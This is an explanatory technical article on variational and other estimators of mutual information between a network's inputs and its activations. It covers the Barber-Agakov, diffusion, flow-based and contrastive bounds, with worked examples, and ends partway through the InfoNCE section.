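# Variational bounds on mutual information as measures of how much a network's activations depend on its inputs

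## What mutual information is and what measuring it in a network involves

Mutual information measures how much the value of one variable reveals about the value of another. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 in his work on communication, where the two variables were the signal that entered a noisy line and the signal that came out. It measures dependence of any form, whereas a correlation coefficient measures only linear dependence. An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. The mutual information between the inputs and the activations at one layer is the amount of information about the input that the layer still carries.

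The mutual information between a network's input X and its activations T is written I(X;T). It is simple to define but much harder to compute for a real network, because it depends on probability distributions that nobody can write down. Since the late 2010s, many researchers have used variational lower bounds, which never exceed the mutual information in expectation and rise towards it as a second model trains. Researchers still disagree about whether these bounds are accurate enough to serve as measurements.

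### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats. The conditional entropy H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who has seen T. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

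I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T).

An equivalent definition uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes by averaging log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of X and T and the product of their marginals, meaning the distribution the pair would have if each variable kept its own frequencies but had no connection to the other:

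I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) log [ p(x,t) / (p(x) p(t)) ].

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio. It is above 1 for pairs that occur together more often than they would by chance, and below 1 for pairs that do so less often.

Suppose images are equally likely to be dark or bright, and one unit in a network switches on for bright images and off for dark ones, but responds wrongly one time in ten.

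| Image | Unit | Joint probability | Product of marginals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bright | on | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| bright | off | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| dark | on | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| dark | off | 0.45 | 0.25 | 1.8 |

The uncertainty about the image is 0.693 nats before observing the unit and −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325 nats afterwards. The mutual information is the difference, 0.368 nats, which is only a little over half of the available information even though the unit is right nine times in ten. Calculating it directly from the table gives the same result, 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.368.

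For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums and densities replace the probabilities. The entropy of a continuous variable, called differential entropy, can be negative and depends on the units of measurement. Mutual information, the difference between two such entropies, is never negative and does not depend on the units, so it has the same meaning as for discrete variables.

### Properties that hold for every distribution

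Some properties of mutual information hold for all distributions, and researchers have used them to build tests for data where the true value is unknown. Mutual information is zero if and only if X and T are independent. Further processing cannot increase it, which is known as the data processing inequality. If a second unit copies the first with independent errors one time in ten, it agrees with the image 82% of the time, and the information drops from 0.368 to 0.222 nats. In a network where each layer computes only from the layer before it, no layer can carry more information about the input than an earlier one did.

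Mutual information also adds up over independent pairs, so two units of the first kind, responding to two unrelated images, carry a total of 0.736 nats about the two images.

Applying the data processing inequality in both directions shows that an invertible transformation leaves mutual information unchanged. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that any continuous function that maps different values to different outputs preserves mutual information, even if it embeds the variable in a space with more dimensions. Estimates of mutual information can still change. When Czyż and colleagues twisted a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud into a spiral, the true value stayed the same, but the estimators they tried generally became less accurate as the twist tightened. A network's layers differ in the geometry of their activations as well as in the information they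 retain, so a gap between the estimates for two layers may come from the geometry alone.

### The measurement in a network

A researcher holds a trained network's weights fixed, draws inputs from some distribution, runs the network on each one and records the activations at one layer. The result is a data set of N pairs (x, t). I(X;T) depends on the choice of inputs, so the same layer in the same network has a different value for photographs of dogs than for photographs of everything. The choice can also limit how large the information can be, since T cannot carry more information about a discrete variable than that variable's entropy. Czyż and colleagues point out that if there are 4,000 classes of image, the information between the class and any representation is at most log 4,000, or about 8.3 nats.

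Mutual information is difficult to measure in a network because the researcher has samples but no distributions, as Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) stress in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. The network's code specifies how T arises from a given x. But the marginal density p(t) is an average over every possible input, and nobody has a formula for the density of natural images or English text. Deterministic networks, in which the same input always gives the same activations, pose a separate problem because their true mutual information is typically either infinite or a constant.

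If the measurement succeeded and gave 10 nats, a researcher studying the network's internals would know how much information about the input the layer retains. Loosely speaking, seeing the layer's activations would narrow the possible inputs by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Comparing layers would show where the network loses information about the input.

The mutual information between a layer and the input does not show which features the layer retains. Suppose images vary in shape and colour, with four equally likely options for each. A layer that keeps only the shape and a layer that keeps only the colour both have a mutual information of log 4, or 1.39 nats. The measure also includes information that every later layer ignores, so it does not show whether the network uses what the layer retains. Nor does it show how accessible the information is. Poole and colleagues note that an invertible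 function can always scramble a representation while preserving its information, so a layer with separated features can have the same mutual information as a layer with those features mixed together.

### A running example with a known answer

Judging an estimator requires a case where the true mutual information is known. In a standard example, which Poole and colleagues took from earlier work and used throughout their comparisons, X and T are 20-dimensional Gaussian vectors. Every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. Each coordinate of X has correlation ρ with the corresponding coordinate of T, and all other correlations are zero.

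For a single pair of coordinates, the variance of X is 1 before anyone sees T and 1 − ρ² afterwards. The differential entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant, so the reduction in entropy is −½ log(1 − ρ²). The 20 pairs are independent of one another, and additivity gives

I(X;T) = −(20/2) log(1 − ρ²).

At ρ = 0.795 the mutual information is 10 nats, or half a nat per coordinate. At ρ = 0.5 it is 2.9 nats, and at ρ = 0.99 it is 39. The example can also be read as a very simple network layer that multiplies each input coordinate by 0.795 and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.607.

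All the difficulty in measuring mutual information lies in estimating the density ratio from samples. In the 10-nat case, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats across pairs, so if the ratio were known, an average over 10,000 pairs would be within about 0.04 nats of the true mutual information.

The example is an easy test, though, because Gaussian dependence is entirely linear. A method that assumes a Gaussian and calculates mutual information from the correlations does very well on it. Czyż and colleagues concluded that testing only on Gaussians makes estimators look better than they are. An estimator's success on this example is therefore only weak evidence that it would work on real activations, although failure would be strong evidence against it.

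### Why counting and nearest neighbours fail in high dimensions

The oldest approach, binning, divides the range of each variable into cells, counts the samples in each cell, and treats the frequencies as probabilities. The running example has 40 coordinates in total, so even splitting each one only into positive and negative values produces 2⁴⁰ cells, about a trillion.

Two errors follow. Coarse cells lose information, so even with unlimited data, the signs alone would yield only about 3.7 of the 10 nats. The second error is worse and comes from having too little data. With 10,000 pairs, almost every pattern of signs in X occurs just once, and so does almost every pattern in T. Counting then gives about log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, for each of the entropies H(X), H(T) and H(X,T). Since the mutual information equals H(X) + H(T) − H(X,T), the estimate is also about 9.2 nats. This estimate depends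 only on the size of the data set, so it would be about the same for independent X and T, whose true mutual information is zero.

Finer cells make the shortage of data worse. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that if each coordinate has a range A and the density has features as small as a, an accurate estimate needs far more than (A/a)^K samples, where K is the total number of coordinates. This number grows exponentially with K, and they report that traditional methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions. In the benchmark by Czyż and colleagues, histogram methods were already unusable once X and T had four dimensions in total.

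Nearest-neighbour methods avoid fixed cells. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published the best-known one in 2004. It finds the k closest neighbours of each pair (x, t), then counts how many samples fall within the same distances in X alone and in T alone. If a pair has close neighbours in both spaces at once but few in either space alone, the variables depend on each other. The method adapts to the data and performs very well in low dimensions. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026), Foresti, Franzese and colleagues found it more accurate than trained bounds on variables of one to three dimensions, with much less computation.

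However, it assumes that the density is roughly constant across each neighbourhood, and in high dimensions the neighbourhoods are too large for that. If 10,000 points are spread evenly through a 40-dimensional cube, a smaller cube that contains one of them on average must have sides 79% as long as the full cube's.

Strong dependence breaks the same assumption even in two dimensions, because the samples then lie along a thin ridge that fills only a small part of each neighbourhood. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, proved that for two scalar variables the number of samples must grow exponentially with the true mutual information. Their proof shows that the Kraskov estimate cannot exceed log(N − 1) + (k − 1)/k, and the same derivation works for vectors. With 10,000 pairs and k = 1 the ceiling is 9.2 nats, so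 the method could not return the correct 10 nats in the running example even under ideal conditions. Gao and colleagues proposed a correction that fits a tilted box to each neighbourhood. It helped considerably with strong relationships between scalar variables, but it still needs close neighbours.

Experimental results are consistent with this. Czyż and colleagues built Gaussian data in which only two pairs of coordinates were correlated and the rest were noise, with a true mutual information of about 1 nat. From 10,000 samples, the Kraskov estimator recovered about 70% of the information when X and T had 5 dimensions each, and 10% when they had 25. The noise coordinates contribute to every distance and outweigh the few informative ones. On 500-dimensional data with a true value of 2.8 nats, Abdelaleem and colleagues obtained between 0.7 and 1.9 nats from the same estimator, which did not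 reach the true value even with a larger sample. Foresti and colleagues could not run nearest-neighbour methods on raw image pixels because calculating the distances took too much computation. A layer of a modern network commonly has hundreds or thousands of activations, well within the range where these methods fail.

Trained bounds were an attempt to get around this. *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that a KL divergence can be written as a maximum over functions. Every candidate function gives a value no higher than the true divergence, and the best one attains it, so a neural network can be trained by gradient descent to search for that function. On scalar Gaussians, the paper's estimator and the nearest-neighbour method both gave values almost indistinguishable from the true mutual information, but the paper's estimator was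 markedly closer on 20-dimensional Gaussians.

A nearest-neighbour method treats the density as flat around each sample and ignores samples further away. A trained network can instead learn a pattern that holds across the whole data set, such as the third coordinate of T following the third coordinate of X, and apply it to new pairs. This advantage depends on a different assumption, that the dependence has a pattern the network can learn from the available samples. If it doesn't, the bound can be far below the true value.

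## Bounds that reconstruct the input from the activations

If a layer retains a lot of information about the input, a second model, called a decoder, should be able to work out the input from the layer's activations. Given an activation vector t, the decoder assigns a probability q(x|t) to each possible input x. For example, a language model that receives t alongside the text is a decoder, since it assigns a probability to every string of tokens (words and word fragments). In 2003, David Barber and Felix Agakov showed how to turn a decoder's accuracy into a lower bound on the mutual information I(X;T).

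### The Barber-Agakov lower bound

Mutual information is the average logarithm of the density ratio. Since p(x,t) = p(t) p(x|t), the ratio equals p(x|t)/p(x). Writing E for the average over pairs of inputs and activations gives

I(X;T) = E[log p(x|t)] − E[log p(x)] = H(X) + E[log p(x|t)].

Nobody can compute p(x|t), the true probability of an input given the activations. Multiplying and dividing by the decoder's probability inside the logarithm gives

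I(X;T) = H(X) + E[log q(x|t)] + E[log p(x|t)/q(x|t)].

The last term is a KL divergence between the true distribution and the decoder's, averaged over activation vectors. It is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

I(X;T) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(x|t)].

The quantity −E[log q(x|t)] is the decoder's cross-entropy loss, the same loss used to train language models. The bound is the entropy of the input minus this loss, so training the decoder raises the bound by lowering the loss. The gap between the bound and the true mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the true distribution p(x|t) and the decoder's q(x|t).

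For the unit that responds correctly to bright and dark images nine times in ten, a decoder that puts a probability of 0.9 on the image the unit indicates has a loss of 0.325 nats, and the bound equals the true mutual information of 0.368 nats. An overconfident decoder that puts 0.99 on that image has a loss of 0.470 nats, and the bound drops to 0.224 nats. At 0.9999 the bound is −0.23 nats, which is true but useless because mutual information is never negative.

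In the 20-dimensional Gaussian example, a tight bound also requires the decoder to have the right variance. The correct decoder predicts 0.795 times t for each coordinate, with a variance of 0.368, and gives a bound equal to the full 10 nats. A decoder with the same predictions but a variance of 1 gives only 6.3 nats. Training a network to minimise squared error amounts to fixing the variance in this way, so a low reconstruction error does not by itself give a tight bound.

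### An upper bound for layers with known noise

The density ratio also equals p(t|x)/p(t). Here the difficult part is the marginal density p(t), and a model q(t) of the activations can take its place:

I(X;T) = E[log p(t|x)/q(t)] − KL(p(t)‖q(t)).

The KL term is subtracted here, so dropping it leaves an upper bound on the mutual information. This bound, called the rate, is the average over inputs of the divergence between p(t|x) and q(t). It equals the mutual information if q(t) is the true marginal.

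Computing the rate requires a formula for p(t|x), so the layer must have random noise of a known form. The Gaussian example meets this requirement if it is treated as a noisy layer. If q(t) is a standard Gaussian, the rate is exactly 10 nats. If q(t) has a variance of 2, the rate is 11.9 nats. Combining this upper bound with the lower bound from the decoder that assumed unit variance would place the mutual information between 6.3 and 11.9 nats.

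Poole and colleagues describe a version of the upper bound that needs no trained model of the activations. For each input in a batch, it replaces q(t) with the average of p(t|x) over the other inputs. This bound can be very loose if the noise is small compared with the distances between the activations for different inputs, because t then has very low density under p(t|x) for every other input.

Most trained networks are deterministic, which makes the rate infinite for any smooth density q(t). The upper bound is therefore useful only if the network was designed with noise or a researcher adds some.

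### The unknown entropy of the input

The lower bound works for networks with or without noise, but it contains H(X), which is unknown for natural images and English text. A generative model's loss on the inputs is an upper bound on H(X), so substituting it for H(X) can push the result above the true mutual information. McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that data alone can't supply a useful lower bound on a large entropy. Contrastive bounds avoid the problem by using a decoder that reweights the data distribution, which makes H(X) cancel.

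H(X) also cancels when a researcher compares layers on the same inputs, and Poole and colleagues note that such comparisons remain possible. Suppose the decoders for two layers T₁ and T₂ have losses L₁ and L₂ and average KL errors D₁ and D₂. Then

I(X;T₁) − I(X;T₂) = (L₂ − L₁) + (D₁ − D₂).

Only the difference between the two layers' lower bounds can be measured. If T₁ carries 10 nats and its decoder misses 4 of them, while T₂ carries 8 nats and its decoder misses 1, the bounds are 6 and 7 nats, which puts the layers in the wrong order. The amounts the decoders miss can differ in either direction, so the difference between two lower bounds is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true difference. A trained decoder's loss cannot prove that a layer has lost information, because another decoder might do better on it.

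A deterministic network allows a partial remedy. If the network computes T₂ from T₁, a decoder for T₂ also works for T₁, because one can compute T₂ first and then decode it. A lower bound for a later layer therefore also holds for every earlier layer. In the example, the 7 nats found at T₂ are also a lower bound for T₁. A bound that rises with depth is a sign that the earlier layer's decoder is inadequate.

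The reconstruction losses rank the layers by usable information, meaning the information that a given family of decoders can extract, if each layer's decoder is the best in that family for that layer. A layer with scrambled features may rank low even if it retains all the information about the input.

### Inputs that the experimenter generates

A researcher who generates the inputs can choose a distribution whose entropy is known. Suppose each input consists of 32 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000. Then H(X) = 32 × log 50,000, or about 346 nats. The researcher runs the network on many such inputs, trains a decoder on the recorded activations and measures its loss on fresh inputs. If the loss is 0.5 nats per token, or 16 nats per input, the activations carry at least 330 nats about the input. The limit on certifying large entropies from data does not apply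 here, because H(X) is calculated from the chosen distribution.

The measured loss is an average over a finite sample, so a confidence interval for the true loss requires a limit on the loss for any one string. Without a limit, a decoder could give zero probability to one string in a million. Its true loss would be infinite, but a test on 10,000 strings would probably miss the problem. McAllester and Stratos give the standard interval for a bounded loss. If no loss exceeds F, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average over N test samples is within F √(log(2/δ)/2N) of the true loss.

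Mixing the decoder with a uniform distribution bounds the loss. If each string's probability is 99% of the decoder's value plus 1% of the uniform value, the loss cannot exceed 346 + log 100, or about 351 nats, and the mixing raises the loss by at most 0.01 nats. With 10,000 test strings and 99% confidence, the margin is 5.7 nats, so the researcher can state that the layer carries at least 324 nats. A million test strings would reduce the margin to 0.6 nats.

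However, the result applies only to random strings, which look nothing like the text that language models train on. A network may well retain a different amount of an ordinary sentence. Templates are a compromise. A passage with ten slots, each filled with one of 100 equally likely words, has an entropy of 46 nats and can still read naturally. A researcher can also sample the inputs from a language model, record the exact probability of each text, and average the negative log probabilities to estimate H(X). These inputs resemble real text, although they follow the model's distribution rather than that of real text.

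### Subtracting one model's loss from another's

For natural inputs, McAllester and Stratos proposed estimating H(X) anyway and giving up the guarantee. Their difference-of-entropies estimator trains one model q(x) on the inputs alone and a decoder q(x|t) on the inputs with the activations, then subtracts the second loss from the first:

Î = −E[log q(x)] + E[log q(x|t)].

Each loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, so the first model's KL error raises the estimate and the decoder's KL error lowers it. The estimate can therefore be above or below the true mutual information. McAllester and Stratos applied the method to English and German translations of the same sentences, using recurrent networks for both models, and obtained an estimate of 38 nats. On shuffled pairs, whose true mutual information should be near zero, they obtained −1.8 nats, even though mutual information cannot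 be negative.

An advantage of this estimate is that both losses are ordinary averages, which converge quickly as the test set grows, even if the entropies are large. The remaining error comes from the models, and more test data does not reduce it. McAllester and Stratos acknowledge that they cannot rule out future models with dramatically lower losses. If a new language model predicted the sentences more accurately without their translations, the first loss would fall, and so would the estimate, unless the decoder improved by as much.

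The model of the inputs doesn't help compare layers, because it shifts every layer's estimate by the same amount. The difference between two layers' estimates is still the difference between their decoder losses.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, describe an estimator that uses three models, one each for the pairs, the inputs and the activations:

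I_GM = E[log q(x,t) − log q(x) − log q(t)].

The error of the three-model estimate can also have either sign, because the KL error of the joint model lowers the estimate and the errors of the two marginal models raise it. The three models may also be inconsistent with one another. A valid density ratio averages exactly 1 over pairs in which x and t are drawn independently. The ratio in the Barber-Agakov bound, q(x|t)/p(x), always meets this condition, but the ratio of three separately trained models is guaranteed to meet it only if training is perfect.

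Small relative errors matter a lot because the log-densities can be much larger than the mutual information. If each log-density is around 1,000 nats, a 1% error in any of them is 10 nats, as much as the mutual information in the Gaussian example. But a batch of K pairs requires only about K evaluations of each model, whereas a contrastive method may have to score all K² combinations.

### Estimators built on normalizing flows

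Later work has tried to make the errors in the separate terms cancel. One approach uses normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks that transform data into a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. Because the transformation f is invertible, the density of the data follows exactly from the Gaussian density p_Z:

log q(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det df(x)|,

where the last term accounts for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x.

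Ni and Lotz (2025), in *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, estimate both entropies with a single flow. Some blocks of its weights feed t into the transformation of x. The flow is a decoder q(x|t) when those blocks are active and a model q(x) of the inputs alone when they are set to zero. Training alternates between the two settings, and the mutual information estimate is the difference between their losses. Ni and Lotz argue that entropies from separately trained models give highly biased estimates. Sharing most of the weights should make the errors in the two entropy estimates more similar, but it doesn't guarantee that they are equal.

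Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows*, use the fact that invertible transformations preserve mutual information. They train one flow for X and another for T to make the transformed pair as close as possible to a joint Gaussian in which each coordinate of one variable correlates with at most one coordinate of the other. The estimate is then −½ Σ log(1 − ρⱼ²), the formula from the Gaussian example with a separate correlation ρⱼ for each pair of coordinates. They prove that the error is at most the KL divergence between the transformed pair's true distribution and the fitted Gaussian. If each transformed variable is exactly Gaussian on its own, the estimate is a lower bound.

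The bound can be very loose. In an example from Butakov and colleagues, one variable is a standard Gaussian and the other is the same number with a randomly chosen sign. Both are Gaussian and their correlation is zero, so the formula gives 0 nats. The true mutual information is infinite, because either number determines the other's absolute value exactly. More flexible flows would not always help. Separate invertible transformations preserve the density ratio of every individual pair, as well as the ratio's average logarithm, so many kinds of dependence can never become jointly Gaussian. Butakov and colleagues also describe a general version that replaces the Gaussian with a more flexible density model but requires more computation.

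### How a diffusion estimator works

The MMG estimator (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calculates mutual information from how much the activations help a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from data, to denoise the input.

The method begins by adding Gaussian noise ε to an input:

z = √(γ/(1+γ)) x + √(1/(1+γ)) ε.

The signal-to-noise ratio γ runs from zero, where z is pure noise, to infinity, where z is the clean input. A denoiser estimates x from z. The denoiser with the smallest mean squared error returns the average of all inputs that could have produced z, weighted by their probability given z. Its error at each γ is the minimum mean square error, mmse(γ).

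Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, showed that these errors determine the probability density exactly. Apart from known terms, −log p(x) is half the integral over γ of the best denoiser's error on x. The same relation holds for p(x|t) if the denoiser also receives the activations. Subtracting one from the other removes the known terms, and averaging over pairs gives

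I(X;T) = ½ ∫ [mmse(γ) − mmse(γ | T)] dγ.

The mutual information is thus half the area between two error curves, one for denoising without the activations and one for denoising with them.

In one coordinate of the Gaussian example, the true mutual information is 0.5 nats. Without T, the best denoiser's error is 1/(1 + γ). Conditioning on T reduces the variance of X from 1 to 0.368, which lowers the error to 0.368/(1 + 0.368γ).

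| Signal-to-noise ratio γ | Error without T | Error with T | Half the area up to γ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.079 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0097 | 0.49 |

The full integral is −½ log 0.368, or 0.5 nats, as it should be. In the table, the two errors differ by little more than 0.01 beyond γ = 10, yet this region contributes about 0.07 nats, a seventh of the total. An accurate estimate is therefore difficult in practice, because it depends on small differences between the errors of two trained denoisers.

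Yu and colleagues train a single network to denoise both with and without t by replacing t with a blank value in half of the training examples. They estimate the integral by sampling noise levels, concentrating on the range where the denoiser's error falls most steeply. Because T is only an extra input to the network, the method doesn't require estimating T's density, which is convenient for a layer with thousands of activations.

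Real denoisers have larger errors than the best possible ones. Excess error when denoising without T raises the estimate and excess error when denoising with T lowers it, so the result is not a bound in either direction. The estimate can even be negative, because it is the difference between two noisy error curves. Yu and colleagues therefore also use an equivalent formula from *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It replaces the gap between the two errors with the average squared distance between the two reconstructions, which is the same for perfect denoisers. This formula can't give a negative value and fluctuates less, but in tests it underestimated large values, because trained networks tend to smooth out the differences between the reconstructions.

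An earlier estimator, *MINDE* (Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi, 2023), uses score functions, the gradients of the log-density of the noisy data. It integrates over all noise levels the squared difference between the score with T and the score without T. Since the best denoiser's output determines the score, this is equivalent to using the distance between reconstructions if the networks are perfect. Any error that the two scores share cancels, so two rather inaccurate scores can still give an accurate estimate.

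The limits that McAllester and Stratos proved apply only to guaranteed lower bounds, so, as Franzese and colleagues say, they don't apply to their estimator, which isn't a bound. But this also means that if a diffusion model gave an estimate of 300 nats, the true mutual information could be lower, whereas the 324 nats certified for random strings is a guaranteed minimum.

### Diffusion for text

Gaussian noise is an awkward fit for text, so diffusion models for language usually hide tokens instead. The model sees a string with some tokens masked and predicts the missing ones. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Discrete Diffusion*, proved that with a perfect predictor, a suitably weighted average of the prediction losses over random masks equals −log p(x) exactly. With two tokens, this comes down to averaging the two orders in which one could predict them:

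−log p(x₁,x₂) = ½[−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂|x₁)] + ½[−log p(x₂) − log p(x₁|x₂)].

Each of the four terms is the loss on a masked token. The result also holds when the predictor is given additional context that is never masked. Jeon and colleagues use a prompt as this context, but a layer's activations could take its place, which would make the model a decoder in the Barber-Agakov sense. The true conditional probabilities minimise the loss, so an imperfect predictor's average loss is higher than H(X|T). For strings with a known entropy, a masked diffusion model would therefore give a valid lower bound on the mutual information.

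Jeon and colleagues argue that their equality makes it safe to subtract one log-likelihood from another, whereas variational bounds offer no guarantee when subtracted, but the subtraction is safe only if the predictor is perfect. With trained networks, subtracting the loss with activations from the loss without them has the same unknown error as any other difference between estimated entropies.

Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi (2026), in *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion*, extend the score-based approach to masked data with an estimator called INFO-SEDD. It needs only one network, trained on pairs, because masking every part of one variable leaves a model of the other alone. They prove that the estimate differs from the true value by at most a multiple of the network's score error, plus a term that vanishes as the masking becomes complete. The multiple includes the string length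 times the vocabulary size. For 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that product is 1.6 million, so the guarantee is useful only if the score error is tiny.

INFO-SEDD's joint version masks both variables, so both must be discrete. Using it on a layer's continuous activations would mean rounding them first. *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation* (Zabarianska, Kholkin and colleagues, 2026) also works with discrete variables, using bridge models that learn to turn samples from one distribution into samples from another.

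## Bounds that tell matched pairs from mismatched ones

A decoder must model everything in an image or a sentence, including details that have nothing to do with the activations. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) points out that an image can contain thousands of bits of information, while naming one of 1,024 categories takes only 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. Contrastive bounds replace the decoder with a critic, a trained function f(x,t) that gives one score to each pair of an input x and an activation vector t. Training raises the score of matched pairs, where the network produced t from x, and lowers the score of mismatched pairs, where t came from some other input. A researcher can make mismatched pairs by shuffling the activations in a data set.

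Below, E is an average over matched pairs and E₀ an average over pairs in which x and t are independent.

### From a decoder to a critic

Poole and colleagues derive the contrastive bounds from the Barber-Agakov bound by building a decoder out of a critic. The decoder takes the distribution of the data and reweights it:

q(x|t) = p(x) e^{f(x,t)} / Z(t).

The normalizing term Z(t) is the average of e^{f(x,t)} over all inputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting this decoder into the Barber-Agakov bound gives

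I(X;T) ≥ H(X) + E[log p(x)] + E[f(x,t)] − E[log Z(t)].

The first two terms cancel, so the unknown entropy of the input disappears:

I(X;T) ≥ E[f(x,t)] − E[log Z(t)].

The best critic is the logarithm of the density ratio plus any function c(t) of the activations. Adding c(t) doesn't affect the bound because it changes both terms by the same amount. With this critic, the decoder equals the true p(x|t), and the bound equals the mutual information.

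The remaining difficulty is Z(t), an average over every possible input that must be computed separately for each activation vector t. If it is estimated from a few sampled inputs, the errors do not average out, because the bound uses the logarithm of the estimate. The Donsker-Varadhan, NWJ and InfoNCE bounds handle this term in three different ways.

### The Donsker-Varadhan bound

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Replacing E[log Z(t)] with the logarithm of the average of Z(t) therefore lowers the bound, or leaves it unchanged:

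I(X;T) ≥ E[f(x,t)] − log E₀[e^{f(x,t)}].

This is the Donsker-Varadhan bound, which Belghazi and colleagues used in their estimator, MINE. Because the normalizing term is now one number for the whole distribution, the best critic is the logarithm of the density ratio plus a constant that can no longer vary with t.

For the example unit that responds correctly to bright and dark images nine times in ten, the logarithm of the ratio averages 0.368 nats over matched pairs. The ratio itself averages 1 over independent pairs, so the normalizing term is log 1 = 0 and the bound equals the true mutual information.

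In practice, a researcher has to replace E₀ with an average over n mismatched pairs. By Jensen's inequality, the expected logarithm of this sample average is lower than the logarithm of the true average. The formula subtracts this term, so the estimate comes out too high on average.

For the bright and dark images, a mismatched pair has a ratio of 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. The average ratio of two such pairs is 1.8 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 0.2 a quarter of the time. The expected logarithm of this average is −0.255, so even with a perfect critic the expected estimate is 0.623 nats, which is 0.255 nats too high. With a single mismatched pair, the expected estimate is 0.879 nats, which is more than the entropy of the image. With ten pairs, it exceeds the true mutual information by about 0.035 nats.

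The overestimate is far larger in the 20-dimensional Gaussian example. The logarithm of the ratio averages −24.4 nats over independent pairs, so a perfect critic and one mismatched pair would give an expected estimate of 34.4 nats instead of 10. Adding mismatched pairs reduces the error only slowly, because the ratio's true average of 1 comes almost entirely from very rare pairs with enormous ratios. A sample that misses them makes the normalizing term too small.

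An imperfect critic lowers MINE's estimate of the mutual information, and sampling error raises it. Poole and colleagues conclude that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A MINE estimate of 12 nats for a layer would therefore not show that the layer carries at least 12 nats of information about the input.

### The NWJ bound

A different inequality moves the normalizing term out of the logarithm. For any positive numbers z and a,

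log z ≤ z/a + log a − 1,

with equality if a = z. Applying it to log Z(t) gives

I(X;T) ≥ E[f(x,t)] − E[Z(t)/a(t) + log a(t) − 1].

This holds for any positive function a(t), which can be a second trained network. Every term is now an ordinary average, so estimates from finite samples are correct on average.

Setting a(t) to the constant e gives the NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan:

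I(X;T) ≥ E[f(x,t)] − (1/e) E₀[e^{f(x,t)}].

Its best critic is exactly 1 plus the logarithm of the density ratio, and adding any other constant lowers the bound. In the bright and dark example, this critic gives 1.368 − 1 = 0.368 nats. Leaving out the 1 gives almost exactly zero, and adding 2 instead of 1 gives −0.35 nats. The Donsker-Varadhan bound is 0.368 nats for all three critics.

Researchers can also use the more general bound with a(t) to repair MINE. Belghazi and colleagues kept a running average of e^{f(x,t)} over recent batches to reduce the bias of their training gradients. Poole and colleagues showed that the resulting gradients are exactly those of the bound above with a(t) set to the running average. Researchers can therefore train a critic as in MINE and then report the value of this bound, which is a valid lower bound in expectation.

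All these guarantees assume that the critic was fixed before the researcher drew the evaluation pairs. A critic with enough parameters can memorise which inputs and activations go together in its training set. The estimate on those pairs would then be high even if X and T were independent, so the final estimate has to come from pairs that were not used in training.

Estimates of the NWJ bound have high variance. The bound's second term averages e^{f(x,t)}, and a few rare pairs dominate that average for the same reason as before. Song and Ermon proved that, with the best critic, the variance of this average grows exponentially with the true mutual information.

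### InfoNCE as a classification task

van den Oord and colleagues introduced InfoNCE as a training objective for networks that predict later parts of a recording, image or text from earlier parts. It is now the most widely used contrastive bound, and it comes from a multiple-choice task.

Take an activation vector t and a list of K inputs. One of them produced t, and the other K − 1 are independent draws from the same distribution of inputs. The task is to say which one produced t. If every position in the list is equally likely, the probability of the list when the match is in position i is p(xᵢ|t) times the product of p(xⱼ) for all the others. Dividing by the product of all K marginal densities leaves only the density ratio of input i, which we can write as rᵢ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that input i is the match is

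P(i) = rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K).

A critic does the same with its own scores, replacing rᵢ with e^{f(xᵢ,t)}. Its cross-entropy loss, L_K, is the average of −log P(i) for the correct input, and the InfoNCE bound is

I(X;T) ≥ log K − L_K.

A critic that gives every input the same score has a loss of log K, which makes the bound zero. If the critic instead always identifies the right input with certainty, the loss falls to zero and the bound rises to log K.

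Adding any function c(t) to the scores multiplies every term in the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. The best critic is therefore the logarithm of the density ratio plus any c(t), as it was for the unnormalized decoder, and it does not depend on K.

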